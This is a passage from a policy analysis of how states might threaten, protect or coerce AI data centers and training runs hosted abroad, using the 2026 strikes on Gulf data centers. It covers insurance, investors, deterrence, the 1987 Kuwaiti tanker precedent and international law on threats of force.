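### A host with ties to both rivals

Some of the Gulf's computing may move to more neutral countries. Atalan reports that Amazon and Microsoft were exploring ways to redirect work from the Emirates and Oman to India and Singapore. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is known to have faced a military threat over a data center, so the discussion of them below is inference.

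If China threatened an American company's training run in Singapore or Malaysia, the host government would probably be quicker to restrict the run than the Emirates would. Both countries trade heavily with China and the United States and would want to avoid choosing between them. They would also have less reason than the Emirates to count on American protection, and more to lose from a break with Beijing. They might present the restriction as ordinary regulation, which Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would make easier.

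A host that gave in to China would create a problem with Washington, which could then demand the same treatment for Chinese companies' training runs. A neutral host could avoid some of this problem with a general rule, such as a ban on all runs above a certain size. A neutral host would also be a more credible inspector than the Emirates if it owned no shares in the developer and had good relations with the threatening government.

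A host state would gain only limited protection by admitting both American and Chinese companies. Responsible Statecraft suggests that the Gulf states lost a hedge when they excluded Chinese providers, because Iran did not attack Chinese data centers. But a Chinese data center in Malaysia would not protect a nearby American one from a Chinese attack. Having Chinese and American companies rent space in the same building might help, because a Chinese missile would then destroy Chinese equipment too.

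Singapore and Malaysia would also differ. Singapore is a city-state with little room to disperse large data centers, and an attack on one could kill many people nearby. That might make China more reluctant to strike, but it would make the threat more frightening for Singapore's government. Malaysia has more space to spread its data centers and keep them away from cities.

### Restriction or protection?

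No Gulf state is known to have closed, limited or inspected an AI project because of Iran's threats. The United Arab Emirates has changed where and how it builds, but it still intends to build five gigawatts of AI computing capacity. This is weak evidence of how a host state would react to a threat against a training run, because restricting AI would not have given Iran what it wanted.

Hosts have restricted AI work under commercial pressure. The Gulf companies gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips, and Malaysia quickly told its data centers to avoid companies that Washington had blacklisted. In both cases the United States made a specific demand about computing and controlled something the host needed. A rival that threatened to attack a training run would also be making a specific demand, and the threat might be as persuasive as the threat of losing chips, though probably less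 so to a host that had already paid for bunkers and interceptors.

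## How do companies, insurers and investors react?

A threat could stop a data center project even if nobody fires a missile. The Emirati leadership can tell G42 to keep building, but American tenants, foreign lenders and insurers decide for themselves whether to risk money and equipment in Abu Dhabi. Reinforced buildings and missile interceptors help a host state only if someone still wants to rent the data centers.

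An insurer that considers an attack more likely will raise its price or refuse to cover the data center. A bank will charge more to lend to the owner. The tenant may put off signing its lease, which will make it harder for the owner to borrow. A cloud company short of chips may send those it has to a safer country. Customers may copy their data elsewhere and not come back.

Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said at a Saudi investment conference in Miami in late March 2026 that the region faced a "risk premium" from the threat of data centers and other infrastructure being "blown up," according to a Semafor column by Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University. A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for a riskier investment. Latitude Media reported the remark in nearly the same words. The remark shows that Washington knew investors were worried, but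 neither account gives the size of the premium. Semafor also reported from Miami that Western bankers had become less willing to travel to the Gulf, though they were still making deals there.

### What a small risk costs

Suppose that a data center and its equipment are worth $30 billion, the reported cost of the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster, and that there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attack will destroy all of it. The expected loss is $300 million a year. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

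| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected loss per year | Expected loss if air defense halves the risk | Chance of a total loss within ten years, without air defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 million | $150 million | about 10% |
| 5% | $1.5 billion | $750 million | about 40% |

An insurer would charge more than the expected loss because it has its own costs and one war could destroy several of the sites it covers. If the site were uninsured, the lender would bear the risk. A bank that normally charges 5 percent interest and would recover nothing after an attack would need to charge about 6.1 percent to break even at the lower risk and 10.5 percent at the higher one.

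Cheap energy can offset some of this. Latitude Media puts industrial electricity in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia at five to six cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the American rate. A site drawing one gigawatt around the clock would save about $480 million a year. That is more than the expected loss at a 1 percent risk, but much less than the loss at 5 percent, even with air defense. The break-even risk is about 1.6 percent a year. This is a rough calculation, and a developer would save less if its alternative were an American state with cheap power.

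Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that hardening features such as perimeter walls and server protection add about 5 to 7 percent to a data center's cost, or $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for a $30 billion site. If these features halved the risk, which is a generous assumption for walls and panels, they would pay for themselves in two to three years at a 5 percent annual risk but in ten to fourteen years at 1 percent. AI chips go out of date well before ten years, so an owner who believes the risk is 1 percent has little financial reason to harden the site.

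Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a data center will be struck. The March strikes affected three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centers, according to Latitude Media, or about 1.3 percent. But Iran was choosing American targets, so this average understates the risk to Amazon and overstates it for a Chinese company nearby.

### War exclusions and who pays

Ordinary insurance may not cover an attack. Abuwasel (2026), a lawyer who litigates in the Emirates, warns in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that standard policies for property damage and lost business frequently exclude acts of war. Companies can buy separate war-risk cover, but Abuwasel says these policies are complex and insurers often contest them.

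Cyber-insurance has a similar gap. Many policies in the Gulf exclude or limit cover for war and state-sponsored attacks, according to research cited by MEPEI, a Middle East policy institute. A company could therefore be uninsured against the cyberattacks on the lower steps of the MAIM escalation ladder as well as against missiles. If the sabotage were covert, the insurer and the company would also have grounds to dispute whether a government was responsible.

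When an exclusion applies, the owner of the damaged property bears the loss. At the Abu Dhabi campus, G42 is paying for the buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* identifies it as the likely owner of the chips too. OpenAI would lose computing time but perhaps not much hardware. G42's lenders would lose money if it couldn't repay them, but the Emirati state would probably rescue a company so close to its leadership.

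The provider may also have to refund its customers. Cloud companies usually rely on force majeure, a legal excuse for failing to perform a contract because of unforeseeable events. Abuwasel points to a 2017 dispute in Dubai over a charter flight that the operator canceled because Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. Courts at three levels ruled against the operator because it had promised a result, not just its best efforts, and had signed the contract during a war, when such disruption was foreseeable. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to treat cloud companies the same way. Amazon could respond that it signed many of its contracts before the Iran war, but that defense isn't available for contracts signed now.

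Suing the attacker is unlikely to help. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to a British company, and in 1923 a tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing because cutting them was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel thinks claims over the 2026 strikes would probably fail for the same reason. The owner of a cluster bombed in peacetime might have a better case, but it would still have to collect the money from a foreign government.

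### Amazon's losses

The March strikes damaged Amazon's buildings and cut their power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage in some places, according to an Amazon update quoted by Tangermann. Latitude Media reported that an internal memo described the Emirati and Bahraini regions as "hard down".

In mid-September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon was still making repairs and had given no completion date. But on September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still trying to restore its systems at two other Emirati sites.

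InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that customers lost anything they had stored only in Amazon's Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Amazon said most customers of the Emirati region had been able to move to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon's announcement was about existing systems and data, so the company could still rebuild the sites with new equipment.

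Amazon's financial loss is hard to estimate because news reports on the September announcement give neither a repair bill nor the value of any charges Amazon waived. Its shares rose by about 3 percent after the March attack, according to Abuwasel, and analysts expected the strikes to make customers pay for backup in a second region. Share prices move for many reasons, and the Gulf is a small part of Amazon's business, but investors did not treat the bombing as a serious blow to the company.

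Some customers looked for replacement capacity outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, two and a half times the capacity of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. However, an inquiry doesn't commit a customer to signing a contract.

### OpenAI's unsigned lease

OpenAI's lease in Abu Dhabi could be the best example of a threat delaying a project that nobody attacked. The Wall Street Journal reported in September, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that the deal to make OpenAI the campus's first tenant "appears to be stalled." People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had not signed, sixteen months after the two governments unveiled the project. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal. It had told Reuters, as The Straits Times reported, that it was making "good progress"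 on its infrastructure priorities in the country, but it did not mention a lease.

The Journal described the strikes as a huge new risk for American companies considering investments in the Gulf. That risk is a plausible reason for OpenAI to wait, but the company has not cited it. There are other plausible reasons, including American export licensing, which had already held up the project before the war while G42 waited for permission to buy Nvidia chips.

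OpenAI was also changing its plans in countries that Iran had not threatened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* reported in April that the company now preferred leasing computing to developing its own sites, and that it had put a British project on hold, citing regulation. This shift only partly explains the delay in Abu Dhabi, because a lease there would fit OpenAI's stated preference.

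OpenAI has not left the Emirates. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One is a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools. Another covers a system that runs on chips inside the country and helps officials check permit applications, starting with food imports.

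The campus lease is not known to be among the four. Selling services to the government takes far less computing than a frontier training run, so OpenAI can earn money in the Emirates without committing to the campus. If the war is why OpenAI hasn't signed the lease, Iran has delayed a large tenancy, though there is no sign of a delay to any of OpenAI's models.

### Projects that continued

Most of the Gulf's big projects have continued. Khazna, the campus's builder, told Fattah and colleagues that customer demand had not slowed. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to be running by December 2026, based on satellite images from November 2025, before the war. Khazna had only just finished the buildings by then, so the war seems to have delayed this phase by a few months at most. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

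Companies have announced new sites since the March strikes, including one in Al Ain. Brookfield confirmed its Qatari venture a week after the strikes, according to Latitude Media. Amazon, which suffered the most damage, is still expanding in Saudi Arabia.

It is easy to blame the war for every delay, and several have other causes.

| Decision or delay | Reported cause | Link to the war |
|---|---|---|
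| Amazon tells customers to leave its Gulf regions | Strike damage | Direct |
| Gulf customers ask about space in India | Fear of more attacks | Strong, though these are only inquiries |
| The Emirates plan to disperse later phases of the campus | Iranian attacks, according to Reuters' sources | Strong |
| OpenAI has not signed its Abu Dhabi lease | None given | Possible |
| G42 waits for Nvidia chips in 2025 | American export licensing | None |
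| OpenAI puts its British project on hold | Regulation | None |
| Khazna's Ajman data center is more than a year late | None given | The original date had passed before the war |

American policy may soon make it even harder to tell why companies change their plans for Gulf data centers. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) reported in November that President Trump's warning to companies building abroad had added a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. An American company that cancels a Gulf data center next year may be more worried about taxes than about drones. However, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Silicon Valley companies exploring whether to move some computing offshore, with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates competing to host it.

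### Can investors stop a training run?

The Middle East Institute argues that Iran struck the data centers to make people hesitate about the Emirates' AI plans, and that it failed. The claim that it failed is mostly right about Gulf investors. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. Some foreign investors were going ahead almost as intensely as before, while others preferred to wait.

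Gulf governments have reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders lack. Ma argues that the projects are part of a state-backed plan for national AI and should not be judged as commercial real estate. According to MEPEI, Yasir al-Rumayyan, the governor of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said at an event in Miami, "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades." The event was meant to attract investment, so he had good reason to sound patient, but the fund's AI company has kept building.

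Tenants of the Gulf's data centers are more vulnerable to threats than the Emirati funds backing them. Ma told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from the big American cloud companies, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers." Anyone threatening force to keep frontier training out of Abu Dhabi would do better to frighten OpenAI and its lenders than the funds.

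Financial pressure has an advantage over an ultimatum because nobody has to back down in public. OpenAI can postpone a lease and call it a business decision, and a bank can refuse a loan without giving a reason.

Investors can leave a threatened country without stopping the developer's work. A lender that refuses to finance a cluster in Abu Dhabi may still finance one in Texas. If the threatening state mainly feared that the developer would lose control of the model, the threat would at best have delayed the work.

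Investors also have the most influence before construction, when they can still withhold their money. Once the chips are running, the owner has already spent most of the $30 billion, and a training run of weeks or months could end before the next loan or insurance renewal. Raising the cost of capital might deter a company from building a cluster, but it is a poor way to make a company stop running one.

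Insurers and lenders also know little about what the chips are computing. They set prices by location, ownership and the chance of war, so a threat against one training run would raise insurance and borrowing costs for nearby data centers that serve banks and delivery apps. Halting the run might not lower those costs, because the missiles would still be within range. The developer would then have borne the cost of complying without any financial reward.

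AI companies may be able to afford even a large premium. At a 5 percent risk, the expected loss of $1.5 billion a year is about 1.2 percent of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. A company that believed it was close to a decisive breakthrough would probably pay the premium.

Investors would have more influence if the threat covered a developer's computing in every country. Suppose China announced that it would attack one company's largest training run wherever it took place. The company could no longer avoid the threat by moving the run to Texas, and shareholders would have to consider the value of the whole company. But China would then be threatening to bomb the United States, and investors might not believe the threat.

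### Public backup insurance

Emily Harding of CSIS has proposed that the American government examine the insurance available to technology companies and, if policies exclude acts of war, consider acting as a backup insurer so that the companies can keep operating. Congress did something similar for terrorism after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when it agreed to share insurers' largest losses.

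Public insurance would weaken financial coercion. If the government promised to pay for a destroyed cluster, a threat would give lenders less reason to raise interest rates and tenants less reason to delay. The insurance would not protect the training run, because replacing 100,000 chips would take time even with the money in hand.

Government cover would move the risk to taxpayers. At the illustrative 5 percent, covering one $30 billion site would cost the government an average of $1.5 billion a year. It would pay nothing in most years, which could make the program look cheaper than it is. Free or underpriced cover would also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. The government could limit this by charging premiums that reflect the risk, or by covering only sites with air defenses and backup copies in another country.

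Harding's proposal is for American companies, so it suits Amazon better than the Abu Dhabi campus. A program limited to American property would probably leave G42 with most of the loss there. Extending the program to G42 would have American taxpayers insure a company that the Emirati leadership controls.

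## Would the company's home government defend a site abroad?

Insurance would pay for a destroyed cluster, but a believable promise to retaliate might prevent the attack. In the Abu Dhabi example, that promise would have to come from Washington, because the Emirates could do little to punish a major power. Strategists use the term extended deterrence for a state's promise to answer an attack on another state, or on assets abroad, as if it were an attack on itself.

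In his account of commitment, Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A government attacked at home has little to decide, but when an ally is attacked, the attacker knows that the government will consider whether the ally is worth a war.

An American promise to defend a data center in Abu Dhabi is even harder to believe. An attack would take no territory and might kill nobody, and much of the destroyed property would be Emirati. If China attacked, American retaliation could start a war between two nuclear powers over a building that an American company rented.

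Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from destroying the cluster and lose 30 from American retaliation. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in three. If air defenses stop half of all attacks, the expected gain falls to 5, and a chance above one in six is enough to deter it, provided Washington would also retaliate for a failed attack. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government whose promises are hard to believe has good reason to pay for defenses: an attacker can then be deterred by a lower chance of retaliation.

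### Tripwires

Governments have often tried to make such promises believable by stationing troops where an attacker would have to kill them. This kind of "tripwire" force is too small to stop an attack, but in theory the deaths of its soldiers would bring their government into the war. Schelling's example is the Allied garrison of 12,000 in West Berlin, 7,000 of them American, which the Soviet army could easily have overrun. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought their deaths would guarantee a wider war.

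In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that the deaths of its soldiers don't commit a government to fight. The United States eventually withdrew from Lebanon after losing troops in Beirut in 1983, and from Somalia after losing troops in Mogadishu in 1993. An attacker that expects American anger may still attack if it can win before reinforcements arrive. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so there may have been no invasion for the garrison there to deter.

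Reiter and Poast's best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, when Kim Il Sung told Stalin that as many as 20,000 American troops were in South Korea, Stalin refused to support an invasion. By September, the North estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, expecting it to succeed before the Americans could respond. They conclude that troops deter an attack when there are enough of them to change the outcome, though they accept that the withdrawal may not have been decisive. The United States did fight for South Korea, so Stalin misjudged the risk, but deterrence had already failed.

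The argument is even stronger for a data center. The attack would be over in minutes, and no counterattack could recover the cluster the way an army can retake a city. The attacker could also avoid killing Americans by telling the staff to leave, as Iran did on March 31.

A stray Chinese missile might kill American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Abu Dhabi campus, which would give Beijing a reason for caution. But American bases in the Emirates and Bahrain did not stop Iran from attacking either country. The United States had more than 50,000 service members in the region by late July, according to CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. Iran's attacks are a poor test of whether troops can deter a first strike, because the war had already begun. If Reiter and Poast are right, the most useful troops near a cluster would be the crews of missile interceptors.

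### Harding's proposal

Harding's March 2026 article for CSIS, which suggested backup insurance, also proposed that the U.S. government promise to retaliate. The government would announce that it viewed an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. It would not name the critical companies, so that the policy could protect many of them "while not tying the U.S. government's hands." It would meet the first test of the policy with "decisive force." Harding argues that the military increasingly depends on these companies, which have no air defenses of their own and may become less willing to support the military if nobody protects them.

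The policy would leave much open if applied to Iran's list of companies. W.Media's *Iran threatens US tech companies* (2026) counts 16 American and two Emirati companies among the 18 the IRGC named on March 31. The policy would presumably cover Microsoft, which shares in the Pentagon's cloud contract, but Tesla and JPMorgan are harder to classify. "Assets" is also ambiguous where several companies share a site. The last column of this table is an inference from Harding's wording.

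| Target | What is American about it | Would the policy cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's data centers in the Emirates | The owner and operator | Almost certainly |
| Batelco's facility in Askar, Bahrain | Amazon's equipment | Probably, though a Bahraini company runs the site |
| The Abu Dhabi campus | The planned tenant and operators | Unclear; G42 owns the buildings and probably the chips |
| Humain's planned data center for xAI | The tenant | Unclear |
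| A JPMorgan office in the Gulf | The company | Only if Washington considers the bank critical |

Schelling would probably have objected to this vagueness. He warns that if a government leaves itself loopholes, its opponent will expect it to use them. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western powers' commitment to the city was loose enough for them to decide that it didn't require knocking the wall down. Their commitment to the western half was much firmer because everyone knew exactly where it was, but how they would respond to a Soviet attack on it was much less certain. Harding's policy, by contrast, is vague about what Washington would defend and fairly definite about how it would respond.

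Harding could reply that a published list would show an attacker which sites it could hit safely. A common example is Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech, which appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. The speech is weak evidence that leaving a place off a list invites an attack, because Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed it as a "smokescreen" in documents cited by Reiter and Poast.

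If the promise of decisive force had been in place on April 1, the strike on Amazon in Bahrain would have been an obvious first test. The United States had already been bombing Iran for a month, so it is unclear what more it would have done. Against China, decisive force could mean nuclear war, and Beijing might reasonably assume that Washington was bluffing.

Brookings warns that if training clusters that are expensive and slow to replace become concentrated abroad, the United States may have to take on new commitments to defend them. It compares this to American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, though it doesn't expect AI computing to become that concentrated. Harding's policy would create such commitments immediately, wherever a critical company decided to build.

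Another party's decision can commit the United States to defending a place. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island beside the Chinese mainland from which they could not easily escape. Schelling writes that this left the United States with "a commitment that we might have preferred not to have." A company that put 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi might likewise commit Washington to defending them, though Washington could prevent this by refusing to let the chips go there.

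### Promises to Qatar and Saudi Arabia

President Trump has already given Qatar, a Gulf state, a written security guarantee. In September 2025 Israel attacked Hamas officials in Doha, the capital, and on September 29 Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025). Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. The order commits the United States to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures," including military force if necessary.

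This is weaker than Harding's formula, because a threat to American security is less than an attack on the United States, and a president could decide that sanctions were an appropriate response. The order doesn't define critical infrastructure, but a large data center would be an obvious candidate, whoever owned it. The mention of critical infrastructure probably adds little protection against missiles, since a missile that hit a data center in Doha would also hit Qatari territory. It could matter more for a destructive cyberattack, if Washington considered that an armed attack.

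The order has little legal force. The next president could easily reverse it, as CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out, and it gives Qatar no right it could enforce in court. The Algemeiner's *Trump Order Pledges US Will Defend Qatar in Event of Attack* noted that it was unclear what would compel Washington to act. Iran had attacked Qatar that June, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States had not responded militarily. The order's requirement that the Pentagon maintain joint plans with Qatar for responding to an attack may have more practical effect than the guarantee itself.

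Saudi Arabia got a weaker commitment from the United States. The two countries signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025, but *Trump-MBS summit* (Gause, 2025) reports that they did not release the text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the agreement makes it easier for American defense companies to operate in the kingdom and secures Saudi money toward American costs, but mentions no promise to defend Saudi Arabia. Trump also designated the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, which does not oblige either country to defend the other (Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step*). Gause writes that Saudis remember Washington doing nothing after Iran attacked their oil facilities in 2019.

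Gause thinks economic ties would be a surer sign of American commitment than an executive order, and that American AI companies could bind the United States and Saudi Arabia together as American oil companies once did. Brookings worries about much the same process from the American side. Riyadh has a reason to host the data centers because Washington might feel obliged to defend them.

Bahrain and the Emirates, the two countries where Iran hit data centers, had no American guarantee like Qatar's. Under Bahrain's 2023 security agreement with the United States, the two governments would meet urgently after an attack to plan a response. The Emirates are not known to have a public American guarantee.

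Iran attacked all four countries in 2026. Trump's order had been in force for five months when the attacks on Qatar began, and his administration is not known to have invoked it. The order didn't deter Iran, but the United States had little left to threaten because it was already bombing Iran.

The Gulf states have looked beyond the United States for help. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense treaty with nuclear-armed Pakistan after the Israeli strike on Doha, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US Pledge to Defend Qatar*. In April 2026, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar all made defense agreements with Ukraine, which has long experience shooting down drones (Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026)). Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said however that Iran's attacks had brought Gulf countries "squarely into our orbit," as the Washington Examiner's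 *Iran's attacks on Gulf States have put them in US 'orbit'* reported. The Gulf states may trust the United States less than before while needing it more.

### Did Washington answer the data-center strikes?

The United States is not known to have carried out any strike specifically in response to the attacks on Amazon. On March 2, the day after the first attacks, it joined six Arab governments in condemning Iran for endangering civilians and damaging civilian infrastructure (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Iran's Missile and Drone Attacks in the Region* (2026)). That description covers Amazon's buildings but is not specific to them.

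When Iran threatened the 18 companies on March 31, the White House replied that the military was prepared "to curtail any attacks by Iran," according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026). The White House promised to stop attacks but did not mention punishing Iran for them. Trump mocked the threat and asked whether Iran would use "BB guns," according to the International Business Times' *Iran denies US 'talks' claim, says Trump has backed down*. Iran hit Amazon's facility in Bahrain the next day.

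American commanders did link other strikes to particular attacks. In June they bombed Iranian radar and air defense sites after Iran attacked an American helicopter, and called this a proportional response to attacks on American forces and commercial ships (CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran's Attack on Apache* (2026)). On July 7 they hit more than 80 targets as an "immediate response" to attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz (CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New Round of Retaliatory Strikes Against Iran* (2026)). On July 29 they struck in response to missiles Iran had fired at American forces the day before.

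The clearest comparison comes from July 21, when Iran announced that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain and American forces bombed Iran that evening. But it was their eleventh night of strikes in a row, and the stated purpose was to protect shipping (CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete 11th Night of Strikes Against Iran* (2026)). The stated purpose was the same the next night. The targets included places where Iran stored drones and missiles, so the bombing may have protected data centers incidentally, but Iran still claimed another attack on Amazon on July 24.

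Washington may have seen no need for a separate response because it was already bombing Iran every night. It may also have cared more about oil than about a cloud region that Amazon's customers had already left. An archived copy of the July 7 announcement lists Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Saudi Arabia as related countries, perhaps because the ships were registered there. If so, the United States retaliated for attacks on foreign ships but made no comparable announcement about American data centers. A working frontier cluster would matter far more to Washington than data centers without customers, so Washington's silence in July is weak evidence of how it would respond to losing such a cluster.

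### Kuwait's tankers

In the 1980s the United States gave formal protection to foreign commercial property in the Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's oil trade, in what became known as the Tanker War. Kuwait supported Iraq, so Iran attacked ships that traded with Kuwait. In late 1986 Kuwait began asking both superpowers for protection. The Soviet Union agreed to lease it three tankers. The Reagan administration wanted to keep Soviet influence out of the Gulf, and in March 1987 it agreed to put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag.

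The change was mostly paperwork. A new Delaware corporation registered the tankers, which received American names and captains, while Kuwait kept the economic benefit. But a ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, so an attack on one of the tankers would now be an attack on an American ship. The US Navy began escorting them in July.

Iran tested the arrangement at once. On July 24, during the first convoy, the tanker Bridgeton hit an Iranian mine. The Navy continued the escorts but did not strike Iran. Washington's responses to two missile attacks in Kuwaiti waters showed how much the flag mattered. On October 15 an Iranian missile hit the Sungari, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, and Washington did not retaliate. The next day another missile hit the Sea Isle City, one of the Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, and wounded 18 people. Three days later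 American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms. The International Court of Justice later found that the United States could not justify this attack as self-defense.

American deaths mattered less than tripwire theory would predict. In May 1987, before the escorts began, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired on the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologized, and the United States did not retaliate. In April 1988 an Iranian mine damaged another frigate, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, but killed nobody. The United States responded by attacking two more oil platforms and sinking or crippling several Iranian vessels. Washington's policy of confronting Iran explains its responses better than the number of deaths does.

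The flag protected the ships that flew it better than it protected shipping in general. Iran mostly avoided the escorted convoys and attacked other vessels, and it hit roughly twice as many ships in 1987 as in 1986. The commitment also led to disaster in July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The United States began protecting ships in the Gulf again in May 2026, this time without putting them under its flag. It privately warned Iran not to interfere, but Iran attacked Navy ships, commercial vessels and the Emirates (Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026)). As in 1987, protection kept trade moving but did not end the attacks. By July 21 American forces had helped about 900 commercial ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to CENTCOM,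 and Iran had attacked more than 30 over three months.

### A flag for data centers

A building can't fly a foreign flag in the way a ship can. The Abu Dhabi campus would remain on Emirati territory even if an American company owned all of it. Washington would have to combine several measures to get the same effect:

- It would publicly name the sites it was protecting, as it did with the eleven tankers.
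- An American-registered company would take ownership of the cluster, even if the money behind it stayed Emirati.
- The Emirates would agree to let American forces defend the site.
- American officials would be able to inspect the computing, so that Washington knew what it was defending.

This would avoid much of the vagueness in Harding's proposal. It would also limit the commitments that worry Brookings, because Washington would choose which sites to protect. But data centers without protection might become more attractive targets, as ships outside the convoys did. And while a tanker needed an escort for only a few days at a time, interceptor crews would have to guard a cluster for as long as it mattered.

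The tankers also differ from a training run in that Iran attacked them to hurt Kuwait and Iraq, and they posed no danger to Iran by themselves. Suppose a government threatened a cluster because it feared the model being trained there. It would see American protection as a sign that Washington wanted the model finished, which could make it more tempted to strike early, before the interceptors were in place. The Soviet Union had no such reason to strike early in Berlin, because the garrison there was not about to produce anything.

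China could also copy the policy. If the United States declared that an attack on certain American data centers abroad was an attack on itself, China could say the same about ByteDance's computing in Malaysia. The United States would then find it harder to threaten a Chinese training run there, and Malaysia would have two foreign powers claiming the right to fight over data centers on its territory.

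## What does international law say about ownership and location?

Declaring a right to use force over a data center doesn't create one under international law. The UN Charter bans force and threats of force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any State." The two exceptions are self-defense and force that the Security Council authorizes. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so neither could expect authorization to bomb the other's computing. A peacetime missile strike on the Abu Dhabi cluster would violate Emirati territory whether the building belonged to G42, OpenAI or anyone else.

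### Threats in peacetime

A threat can break the law even if no attack follows. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be. Hood and Cormier (2026), in *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, apply this rule to nuclear weapons. They find that an illegal threat is an open or implied promise of force that a state directs at, and communicates to, a specific party. The threat must also be credible, which only requires that the threatened government have good reason to believe the other side is seriously considering an attack.

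General warnings are harder to condemn. Hood and Cormier think most nuclear deterrence policies are legal because they address the whole world, though a policy aimed at one state may not be. A government that announced, in line with MAIM, that it would disable any project seeking AI dominance might use the same defense. It could not use that defense for a demand such as "Stop the run in Abu Dhabi by June 30." Following Schelling's advice to make a precise demand would therefore make a threat more likely to work but also more clearly illegal.

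The threatener would still need a legal justification for using force. Self-defense requires that an armed attack has happened or is imminent, and that the force used is necessary and proportionate. In 2016 the United States flew a nuclear-capable bomber over South Korea in response to a North Korean nuclear test. Hood and Cormier consider this an illegal threat, because the test was neither an armed attack nor evidence that one was imminent. A training run is even further from an attack than a nuclear test. The threatener could argue that the finished model would let the United States disarm it, but that is a prediction about what the United States could do later. If the threatener mainly fears that the developer will lose control of the model, it can't identify anyone who is planning an attack.

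Addressing the ultimatum to OpenAI instead of a government would probably not help, because the missiles would still be aimed at Emirati territory and the Emirati government would soon hear about the threat.

### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

The threatener might reply that OpenAI is working for the American government. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has written rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, explains how they apply to armed groups. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies and of bodies it has given governmental powers. It is responsible for anyone else's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later clearly adopted it as its own. The ICJ requires "effective" control, which Tsagourias takes to mean that the conduct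 could not have happened without the state's input.

By that standard, the Abu Dhabi run would probably count as OpenAI's act alone. The US government licenses the chips and buys AI services, but neither amounts to directing a particular training run. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the government can stop a company, but that is different from controlling what the company does. President Trump helped unveil the campus, but he did not thereby adopt OpenAI's future training runs as American acts. Tsagourias thinks that even the Iranian president's reported congratulations to Hamas after its October 2023 attack on Israel did not make the attack Iran's. The result would be different if the Pentagon had ordered the model and supervised its training.

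G42 is a harder case because a senior Emirati official controls it. But the legal test is who directed the conduct that the threatener objects to, and G42 supplies the building and the power.

A state threatening force would gain very little by proving that a private AI firm works for its government. Even if every engineer at OpenAI worked for the Pentagon, training a model would still not be an armed attack.

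### Unwilling or unable hosts

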